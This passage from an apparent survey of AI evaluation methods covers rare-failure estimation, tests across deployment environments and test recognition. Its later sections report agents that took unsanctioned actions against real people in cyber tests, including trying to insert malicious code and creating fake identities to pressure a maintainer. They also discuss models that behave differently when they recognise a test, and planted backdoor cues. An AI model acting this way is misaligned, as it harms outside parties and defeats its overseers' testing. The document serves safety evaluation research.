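Angell and colleagues approximate it for the answers to a fixed request. They take the average difference in a model's internal activity between safe and unsafe examples, and add a multiple of it to the activity while the model writes, which makes harmful answers more common. The weight of an answer is a product of one probability ratio per token, so it can become extremely small. If every ratio were 0.9, an answer of 500 tokens would have a weight of about 10⁻²³. In some configurations, they therefore use the altered model for only the first part of an answer. The original model writes the rest, where every ratio is 1. They can also mix the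 two models' probabilities at each token.

With this method, the researchers matched estimates from plain sampling using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers. However, their reference figures came from 10,000 plain samples per request, which would contain only one harmful answer on average at a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the comparison can't confirm accuracy for much rarer answers. They also found that rewording a request without adversarial intent could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the probability for another.

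### Using gradients to search for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) applied importance sampling to rare inputs instead of rare answers. Their targets were the rare tokens described earlier, whose true probabilities they had found from 2³² random inputs per distribution. The models always chose the token with the highest logit, the score a model computes for each possible next token. The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long, with each token drawn independently. The eight input distributions included hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code, English words and Spanish text. Each method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls per estimate, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

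Their first sampler uses slopes. For each position in the input, it estimates how much each possible token would raise the target's logit, using the gradient averaged over many inputs. If that score is sᵢ(x) for token x at position i, the new probability is proportional to

Pᵢ(x) × e^(sᵢ(x)/T),

where a lower temperature T favours high-scoring tokens more strongly. The scores depend on which inputs are sampled, and the sampling depends on the scores, so the method updates each in turn over 256 batches.

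This is first-order sensitivity averaged over inputs, and it can miss interactions between tokens. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens match. Suppose there are 100 equally common words. No word raises the logit by itself, and each is equally likely to match its neighbour, so all 100 get the same score and the scores don't steer the sampler towards any of them. If the sampler happens to settle on one word for both positions, it will produce only one of the 100 kinds of match, and the resulting estimate will typically be 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is 1 in 100.

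The second sampler scores the whole input. It aims for a distribution proportional to P(x)e^(z(x)/T), where z(x) is the target's logit on input x. It can't draw from this distribution directly, so it uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a random walk that visits each input in proportion to its desired probability:

1. Pick a random position in the current input.
2. Use the gradient there to propose a replacement token.
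3. Compute the target's logit on the new input, and accept or reject the change at random, with a probability that keeps the walk's long-run distribution correct.
4. Repeat, discard the early part of the walk, and weight the remaining inputs as in ordinary importance sampling.

In the matching example, the walk can change one word to match the other and will then tend to keep the pair. But to get from one matching pair to another, it has to pass through a mismatch, which it will usually reject if T is low. It can therefore represent the interaction but may take a long time to explore all the matching pairs.

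### Activation extrapolation

Both samplers have to find an input that produces the target token. Activation extrapolation instead fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. Wu and Hilton's main version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record its final activations, the vectors from which it computes its logits.
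2. Whiten them, which means rescaling and recombining the coordinates so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model choose the target token.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part along that direction and a remainder.
5. Combine every part with every remainder, and calculate the share of the n² combinations that produce the target.

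With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, the same as the number of samples in the brute-force calculation. The gain is largest if both pieces contribute equally to the failure, in which case QLD needs only about 1/√p inputs instead of 1/p. If only one piece matters, there is no gain. QLD also assumes that the pieces are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated.

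The table shows the typical factor by which each method was wrong, calculated from Wu and Hilton's mean squared errors in log-probability. The normal fit is a simpler form of extrapolation that models the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The constant is the best single guess for all tokens.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13 | 14 | 14 |
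| Normal fit | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Gradient sampler | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Metropolis–Hastings sampler | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The gradient sampler performed best on the smallest model and became less accurate as the models grew. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are less linear and have more interactions between tokens. The results fit this explanation, but they cover only three models. Accuracy also varied between input distributions. On the four-layer model, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler was typically wrong by a factor of 2.7 on prompts with a repeated fill-in pattern and 9.0 on Spanish text. The gradient sampler was typically wrong by factors of 8.5 and 6.4, respectively.

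These figures overstate how accurate every method would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a tester with a new model would not have. The adjustment also replaced estimates of zero, for which the logarithm is undefined.

More samples improved QLD, but its accuracy levelled off below that of the two samplers, which suggests that the independence assumption is its main weakness. The experiments covered only single tokens and inputs with independent tokens. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to complete answers and describes the field as being at an early stage.

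### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting turns one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. It needs a risk score, a continuous number that measures how close an input comes to causing a failure.

1. Draw a population of inputs from the original distribution and score them.
2. Set a threshold that, say, the top 40% reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until the population is back to its original size.
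4. Move each copy at random many times, in a way that preserves the original distribution above the threshold, and reject any move that falls below it.
5. Repeat with a higher threshold until it reaches the failure level, then multiply the surviving fractions together.

If 40% of inputs survive each round, 15 rounds reach a probability of 0.4¹⁵, about one in a million. The method depends on the score rising before the failure occurs. It therefore does not work for the idealised three-word cue described earlier, because the survivors are no closer to causing a failure than the inputs they replaced.

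When the randomness is in the model's answers, the population can consist of partial answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically shift the sampling budget towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. All the text still comes from the original model, and the method needs no extra training. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

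The ideal score for a partly written answer is the probability that it will end in the rare event. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that before the first token, this score is the probability p that the tester wants to estimate. Training a model to predict the score is also hard, because ordinary sampling produces only about one example of the event per 1/p answers. Testers therefore have to use an imperfect score, and a poor one can direct the search away from the failures.

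### When underestimates cost more

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) moved splitting from text to activations, where small steps are possible. They fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to whitened final activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs, then ran splitting on 2,000 points drawn from those activations, with 900 moves per point in each round. The risk score was the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the top logit when the score reaches zero.

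They also changed how to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton's main loss was p/e − ln(p/e) − 1, where p is the true probability and e the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, one ten times too high costs 1.4, and an estimate of zero costs infinity. Parulekar and Liu replace this with

p^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from t = p to t = e.

The small positive constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When ε is negligible, α = 1.5 penalizes both equally, and α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss. The factor in front keeps the loss for a given relative error about the same for every p.

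Parulekar and Liu compared the methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark without adjusting the estimates. The table shows average losses for models with one, two and four layers.

| Method | Equal costs (α = 1.5) | Underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting on activations | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,550 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,020 / 857 |
| Gradient sampler | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
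| Metropolis–Hastings sampler | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, splitting does better than QLD on two models and roughly matches it on the third. When underestimates are penalized more, QLD does better on all three because it tends to overestimate. A few severe misses strongly affect the second column. On the two-layer model, hexadecimal strings account for over 90% of splitting's loss.

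The two importance samplers, which did best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, do worst here. They often found no input that produced the target and so returned zero. The earlier adjustment had concealed these zeros. The size of the samplers' losses depends on the choice of ε, so it means little. Parulekar and Liu also corrected an error in the published code for QLD, which improved its results. Wu and Hilton had noted minor bugs in the same part of the code but expected them to have no effect.

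All four methods are still inaccurate without adjustment. With equal penalties, an average loss of 17 is equivalent to every estimate being wrong by a factor of about 110. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token. Its advantage was clearest for the rarest tokens, but on the two larger models QLD did better for tokens more common than about one in two million. The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are also uncertain, with a relative standard error of 48% for a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

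The results from splitting also depend on the assumed tail. Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimates for 12 tokens on hexadecimal strings with different tails. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. The share fell to 8% with the heavy-tailed distribution from their main experiment and to zero with an even heavier tail. Splitting can calculate a rare probability accurately under the fitted distribution, but ordinary activations contain little information about whether that distribution has the right tail.

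### Expanding around the likeliest failure

Structural engineers have a similar problem when they estimate the chance that a rare combination of loads and weak materials will make a structure fail. Their first-order reliability method uses a slope, but measures it at the edge of failure instead of at the normal operating point:

1. Convert the uncertain inputs into independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1.
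2. Find the failing point closest to the origin. This is the likeliest failure, because the normal density falls with distance.
3. Replace the boundary between safe and failing inputs with a flat one that touches it at that point.
4. Calculate the probability beyond the flat boundary, which is Ψ(−b), where b is the distance from the origin and Ψ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

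In the earlier example, a normally distributed input causes a failure whenever it is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. The slope and curvature of the response are both zero at the mean, so a local expansion there predicts no failures anywhere. The reliability method gives the exact probability, Ψ(−4.75), or about one in a million.

The second-order method adds the curvature of the boundary. If the boundary bends away from the origin with curvature κ₁, κ₂ and so on in the directions along it, the estimate becomes approximately

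Ψ(−b) × 1/√[(1 + bκ₁)(1 + bκ₂)…].

With b = 4.75, a curvature of 0.2 in each of ten directions lowers the estimated probability by a factor of 28, while a curvature of −0.1 in each, where the boundary bends towards the origin, raises it by a factor of 25. Small curvatures can therefore change the estimate greatly when the boundary curves in many directions. Both methods require a search for the closest failing point, and they miss any region of failures that the search does not find.

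QLD's third step solves the same geometric problem as these methods, though Wu and Hilton don't make the comparison. If the activations are normally distributed, the shortest whitened vector that produces the target token is the most likely failure. The search is easier at the final layer than in most engineering problems because the model outputs the target token only when its logit is higher than every other token's, and each of those conditions has a flat boundary. The failing region is therefore convex and has a single point closest to the origin.

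The first-order reliability method would then use the vector's length and report Ψ(−b). QLD uses only the vector's direction, takes the spread of activations from real samples, and checks each combination against the exact failing region. It therefore doesn't have to assume a normal distribution or a flat boundary, but it does have to assume independence, which the engineers get from their conversion.

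The failing region is convex, so it lies entirely beyond the flat boundary. If whitened activations were exactly normal, the failure probability would be at most Ψ(−b), which is one in a million for b = 4.75. If the tester knows only their mean and covariance and assumes nothing else about the tail, the best upper limit on the probability beyond the flat boundary is 1/(1 + b²), or 4.2% for the same b.

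### Could an estimate reveal a failure that no search finds?

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the probability of a failure could be estimated even when the failure is too rare to sample, and that this would help detect a model that behaves well in testing in order to cause harm later. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so it would be more likely than a harmless model to cause a catastrophe in testing, even if its mistakes were too rare for testers to find. The estimate would only need to be accurate enough to tell the two models apart.

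Estimation can be easier than search. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. But if a model fails when the hash of its input equals a stored value, this estimate is the same whether the developer picked that value at random or computed it from a secret phrase that an attacker knows. The Alignment Research Center accepts that a good estimate would have to account for how the value was chosen, and hopes to recover this information by following the training process.

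Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate how the mean, covariance and higher-order statistics of the activations change from layer to layer, without running any inputs. In experiments on very simple networks, with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method was in some cases over 100 times more efficient than sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. But the networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs. Training changes weights in ways that are far from random, and those changes could cause a hidden failure.

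On trained transformers, QLD and splitting gave positive estimates for tokens where the importance samplers had found no triggering input. This supports the claim, but the benchmark couldn't measure false alarms because it only included tokens that had appeared in the brute-force samples. Both methods can also assign probability to activations that no text would produce. A fairer test would add tokens that never appeared in the 2³² samples and count how often each method's estimate was too high. By the 3/n rule, the probabilities of these tokens are below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so any estimate above that would count as too high.

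Neither method would reliably detect a planted cue. Both use only activations from ordinary inputs and the weights that turn final activations into logits, so a cue planted in the earlier layers without changing either would not affect the estimate.

A method that follows the weights of every layer could in principle detect such a cue. Suppose it finds three internal features that each detect one word of the cue, and each word appears in its place once in 10,000 inputs. If the words are independent, the complete cue has a probability of 10⁻¹², and the method can calculate this without constructing the cue. The Alignment Research Center gives a similar example with 20 features, each active 1% of the time, for a joint probability of 10⁻⁴⁰.

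The weakness is again the assumption of independence. If those 20 features always became active together, the true probability would be 1%. The Center gives an example of how layer-by-layer calculations can miss such connections. One layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes it again and checks that the answers match. They always do, but a method that treats them as two independent coin flips estimates a 50% chance of a match. The Center considers its layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for this and other reasons, and acknowledges that accurate estimation is at least NP-hard in general. When it published the proposal, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

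The claim is plausible in principle but so far unproven for failures that someone has hidden in a trained language model. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the input distribution that the tester specified. The Center describes a model that will misbehave only when it receives a particular input. The model predicts that this input will occur in use, but the testers don't know about it and can't produce it. If their distribution gives that input zero probability, the input adds nothing to the estimated risk.

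## Testing behaviour across deployment environments

A tester can run the model under other input distributions that might occur in deployment, rather than estimate failures under just one. In an environment test, the tester picks one or more of these, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and reports the change in the behaviour measure under each, M(Qⱼ) − M(P). The new conditions might be foggier photographs, another hospital's patients, or a computer system whose tools behave differently.

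Tests across deployment environments measure a model's behaviour directly, without a local expansion, but only in the environments the tester tried. They fall between small perturbations and rare extremes. The changes are usually too large for the results to give a local slope, and the results don't measure tail exposure because the tester doesn't search for the worst environment.

Applying the result to any other environment requires a further assumption, such as that the tester picked the J tested environments at random from the same source that will supply the next one. Under that assumption, and ignoring ties and sampling error, the chance that the model does worse in the next environment than in any of the J tested is 1/(J + 1), or 9% for ten tested environments and 50% for one. This probability doesn't limit how much worse the model could do.

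### Graded corruptions and real changes

One test design increases a corruption in steps and records the model's response at each step. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The paper found that image classifiers had become more accurate on corrupted images over the years, mainly because they had become more accurate in general. The extra error due to corruption had hardly changed.

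The benchmark's main score averages over the five levels, which hides how the error rate changes from one level to the next. Error rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% have the same average as 10, 10, 10, 20 and 100%, but only the second set jumps sharply at the last level. The levels of different corruptions also have no common unit, so a steeper curve for fog than for blur doesn't show that a classifier is more sensitive to fog.

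Another design uses data from new places or times. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collected ten datasets with changes of this kind, including tissue slides from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from new cameras. Seegmiller and Preum applied the same design to language models by comparing chatbot prompts from different periods and regions. Such changes are more realistic than artificial fog, but the tester can't increase them gradually, so the results are separate points instead of a curve.

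Results in the old environment can still help predict those in a new one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many image classifiers and found that, for many shifts, accuracy on new data followed accuracy on old data closely. The relation was nearly a straight line after they transformed both accuracies with Ψ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Suppose the line is

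Ψ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Ψ⁻¹(old accuracy) − 0.5.

On a line relating accuracy on old data to accuracy on new data, a classifier that scores 90% on the old data gets 78% on the new data, and one that scores 95% gets 87%. A tester can fit this line only after running some models in the new environment. The pattern was weaker for some shifts, including the tissue slides. Because the line describes average accuracy, two models at the same point on it can have very different rare failures.

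### Dividing up a drop in performance

A fall in accuracy doesn't show a developer what to fix, because difficult inputs may have become more common, the correct answers may have changed, or the model may be handling new inputs badly. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the drop between these three causes.

Let R_P(x) be the average loss on input x in the old environment and R_Q(x) the average loss on the same input in the new one. A tester can compare the two only on inputs that occur in both environments. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives each input a probability proportional to

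p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

where p and q are its old and new probabilities. The total change is then the sum of three terms:

- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of moving from the old inputs to the shared ones.
- E_S[R_Q − R_P], the effect of a changed relation between inputs and answers.
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of moving from the shared inputs to the new ones.

Suppose a company's assistant starts to receive legal questions, and a product update makes some of its technical answers wrong.

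| Request | Old share | New share | Share in S | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 60% | 30% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Technical | 40% | 40% | 50% | 15% | 25% |
| Legal | 0% | 30% | 0% | Unknown | 40% |

The overall error rate rises from 9% to 23.5%. On the shared distribution, the error rate is 10% with the old answers and 15% with the new ones. The three terms are therefore 1, 5 and 8.5 percentage points, which add up to the rise of 14.5 points.

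A simpler method has only two terms, one for changed inputs and one for changed answers. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from this method and then looks for subgroups in which performance fell a lot. But the two-term method needs the old error rate on legal questions, which the old data can't provide.

Cai and colleagues estimate their terms by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. When there are equal amounts of old and new data, they weight each old case by the estimated probability that it is new, and each new case by the estimated probability that it is old. These weights never exceed 1 before rescaling, unlike the ratios in ordinary reweighting.

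In one experiment, researchers trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, then used it in Maryland. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. Most of the drop, 6.29 percentage points (standard error 0.97), came from a changed relation between inputs and answers. The other two terms were 0.78 and 1.35 points, with standard errors of 0.66 and 0.68. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the model raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

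The diagnosis also depends on which variables were recorded. If the data had included education, some of this shift would have counted as changed inputs. A large middle term therefore doesn't prove that the rule connecting causes to outcomes has changed.

The two terms for changed inputs can be hard to interpret separately, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between them is somewhat arbitrary. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, the last term accounted for almost all of a 17-point drop in the general population, and collecting data on older people helped. When the training data included all ages but had too many young people, the last term was again the largest, at 5.15 points compared with 2.03 for the first. This time they didn't need new data, because reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

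They also used the method to explain why a technique for handling shifts had failed on satellite images from WILDS. The technique trains a network to represent old and new images so similarly that a classifier can't tell them apart. It reduced the two input terms from 7.4 points to 1.7, but the middle term rose from about zero to 5.3. The representations matched, but the same representation corresponded to different answers in the two periods.

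The method needs correct answers from the new environment. It works only for averages, so it doesn't apply directly to the loss of the worst subgroup. It is also invalid if the old and new inputs don't overlap.

### Changing an agent's tools and surroundings

A tester can keep an agent's task fixed and change what happens when the agent acts. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) describes an environment by its transition rule, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. An unreliable tool changes this rule, so the best course of action may change too. An agent that does very well under the old rule may therefore do badly under the new one.

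Small changes can also add up over a long task. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 99.5% of the time, the agent completes 78% of tasks. If the success rate per step falls to 99%, it completes only 61%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 airline customer service tasks from another called τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then made three kinds of change:

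- They injected faults such as failed logins and broken tool calls, with a probability of 0.2.
- They altered the names and data formats in the tools' interfaces.
- They gave each task five paraphrased instructions.

For each change, Rabanser and colleagues divided the success rate after the change by the original rate and capped the result at 1. Most models scored close to 1 for faults and altered interfaces, but scores for paraphrases varied substantially between models. They find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures but struggle with reworded requests. If the fault probability applies to each call independently, an agent that makes ten calls has an 89% chance of meeting at least one fault. The high scores therefore suggest that most agents retry or find another way.

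The capped ratio has two weaknesses. First, its average falls below 1 even when a change has no effect, because random variation pushes some ratios below 1 and the cap lowers any above 1 to exactly 1. With a standard error of 0.08, for example, the average would be 0.97. Second, the ratio can rise just because a model is more accurate. In the earlier example, it is 0.87 for the less accurate classifier and 0.92 for the more accurate one, even though both lie on the same straight line relating old and new accuracy.

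Rabanser and colleagues note that they tested only a subset of the changes agents face in practice. On one task set, Singh and colleagues' deliberately disruptive environments gave a ratio of only 0.63, so high scores under ordinary changes are weak evidence of how an agent will handle changes chosen to disrupt it. *AgentPerturb* (2026), which changed user messages, procedures, earlier context and tool descriptions, also found consistent drops in performance across ten models. The part of the interaction that changed mattered more than the type of change, and the most damaging changes differed between task environments.

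Some of an agent's failures occur even when its environment hasn't changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) ran agents three times on each task in a fixed environment. It compared these runs with a set made up of one of them and two runs in environments that differed only cosmetically.

| Agent | Average success, fixed | Average success, varied | All three succeed, fixed | All three succeed, varied |
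|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Kimi | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Its average success rate in the fixed environment was 70.2%, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 61.2% of tasks, a gap of 9 points even though the environment had not changed. Cosmetic changes lowered the figure by another 5.5 points. A tester who ran each environment once could not have separated the effect of these changes from the variation between runs.

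The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives formulas for an agent's average success across altered environments and for its worst-case success, which counts a task only if the agent completes it in every environment. An agent that completes eight of ten tasks in each of three environments has an average success of 80%. Its worst-case success is also 80% if it fails the same two tasks each time, but only 40% if it never fails the same task twice.

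### Nineteen actions in ten runs

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows how much an agent's surroundings can matter. AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding protected data, on a simulated network. It deliberately allowed access to the live internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Both choices were common in such tests.

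AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

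Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The table adds 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which assume that runs are independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
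| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The overall rate of 8.2% depends on how many runs each model had. If AISI had used only Mythos 5, the expected rate would have been about 21%.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left messages, accounts and instructions on GitHub, a public platform for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. The agents' changes also meant that later runs took place on a slightly different internet from earlier ones. The amount of dependence is unknown, but if it doubled the variance of the estimate, the 122 runs would contain as much information as 61 independent ones, and the overall interval would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%.

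Some runs also had incorrect instructions, so the agent believed it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make such behaviour more likely, but some agents also behaved this way when they had everything they needed.

These figures prove that the behaviour is possible, and they give a minimum rate for any deployment that sometimes reproduces the test's conditions. If one session in 10,000 with Mythos 5 had the same kind of task, open internet access and no classifiers, those sessions alone would produce about two runs with unsanctioned actions per 100,000 sessions. The test gives no direct information about the other 9,999 sessions in each 10,000. Runs with classifiers off don't overlap with sessions that have them on, so a tester can't use Cai and colleagues' method to extrapolate from one to the other. The tester would have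 to run the model with the classifiers on, or find other evidence of what the classifiers would block.

Incident rates can vary widely between environments. The first scan in Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of incidents in its own cyber tests covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude models might have had internet access, and found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems. That is about 4 per 100,000, compared with 21 per 100 for Mythos 5 in AISI's test. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted only unauthorised access, its transcripts came from many models and tasks, and its first scan missed some transcripts. But a difference this large is a good reason not to apply either rate to a third environment.

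### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test. Let a be its failure rate when it treats a situation as a test, and b its failure rate when it treats the situation as real. If it treats a share t of test cases and a share d of deployment cases as tests, and nothing else differs, then

test failure rate − deployment failure rate = (t − d)(a − b).

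Suppose t = 90%, d = 5%, a = 0.1% and b = 5%. The failure rate is then 0.6% in the test and 4.8% in deployment. Recognition is all or nothing here, and a small detail, such as an implausible company name, could trigger it. The test and deployment prompts might therefore be very close by any measure of distance between texts. If the model recognises every test case, the results contain no information about b, no matter how many prompts the tester tries or how precisely they measure the slope between prompts.

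Tests can also overestimate the failure rate in deployment. With a = 5% and b = 0.1%, the test failure rate is 4.5% and the deployment rate is 0.3%. This could happen if a model would attack a target it considers simulated but not one it considers real.

Anthropic found some evidence for this in its newer models. It simulated an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In a version with no solution within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

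For Mythos 5 itself, a and b seem to be much closer together. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence about its surroundings. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

AISI's follow-up to its own incident reached a similar conclusion. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked in simulated situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of its progress to make clear that the target was a real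 person unconnected to the test, but the attack rate did not fall.

A model's statements are a poor way to measure a and b. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic showed individual pieces of the same evidence to separate copies of the model, without the preceding transcript, the copies were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. The Indian Express also reports that Mythos 5's mistaken justifications always favoured the view that its targets were simulated. Honest confusion would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

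This suggests that the stated belief may sometimes result from the model's pursuit of its task instead of causing its behaviour. If so, sorting runs by what the model wrote and comparing their failure rates would exaggerate the effect of recognising a test. Anthropic initially explained the incidents by saying that Claude believed its targets were part of a simulation, and later regretted making such a strong claim based only on what the model had said. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated.

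Test recognition also makes improvements harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the evaluation. Anthropic has some evidence that training was the cause, since more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But a model that had only become better at recognising tests could show the same drop from 80% to 30%. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would have to vary the cues that reveal a test while keeping the opportunity for harm the same.

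### Tests built from real episodes

One way to narrow the gap is to build tests from realistic deployment data. This can work even if the model still behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the first example, if realistic material lowers t from 90% to 15% and a and b stay the same, the test failure rate rises from 0.6% to 4.3%, close to the deployment rate of 4.8%.

Anthropic's replays of real incidents offer some support for this approach. An internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but when Anthropic restarted it from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, proceeded much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.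 Those tests had never combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no solution within its scope.

Replays can also compare models in the same realistic situation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the AISI transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. These rates apply only to runs that have reached that point. If one run in 20 reached it, the overall rate for Mythos 5 by this route would be about 4%. The other models might reach that point more or less often than Mythos 5.

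This is good evidence that real episodes can reveal behaviour that invented tests missed. It is weaker evidence that replays predict how often the behaviour will occur in deployment, because Anthropic chose episodes in which something had already gone wrong. A random sample of ordinary sessions would avoid that problem but contain few serious failures. Once an agent departs from the recording, the tester also has to simulate the environment's responses, which may again let the agent recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic describes building tests that represent deployment behaviour as an open research problem.

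Tests in the real world are the most realistic, but a failure there can hurt people outside the test. AISI (2026) now holds that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. It no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests, and is building finer controls intended to keep the tests realistic. Blocking connections makes a test safer, but may also give the agent evidence that it isn't in the real world.
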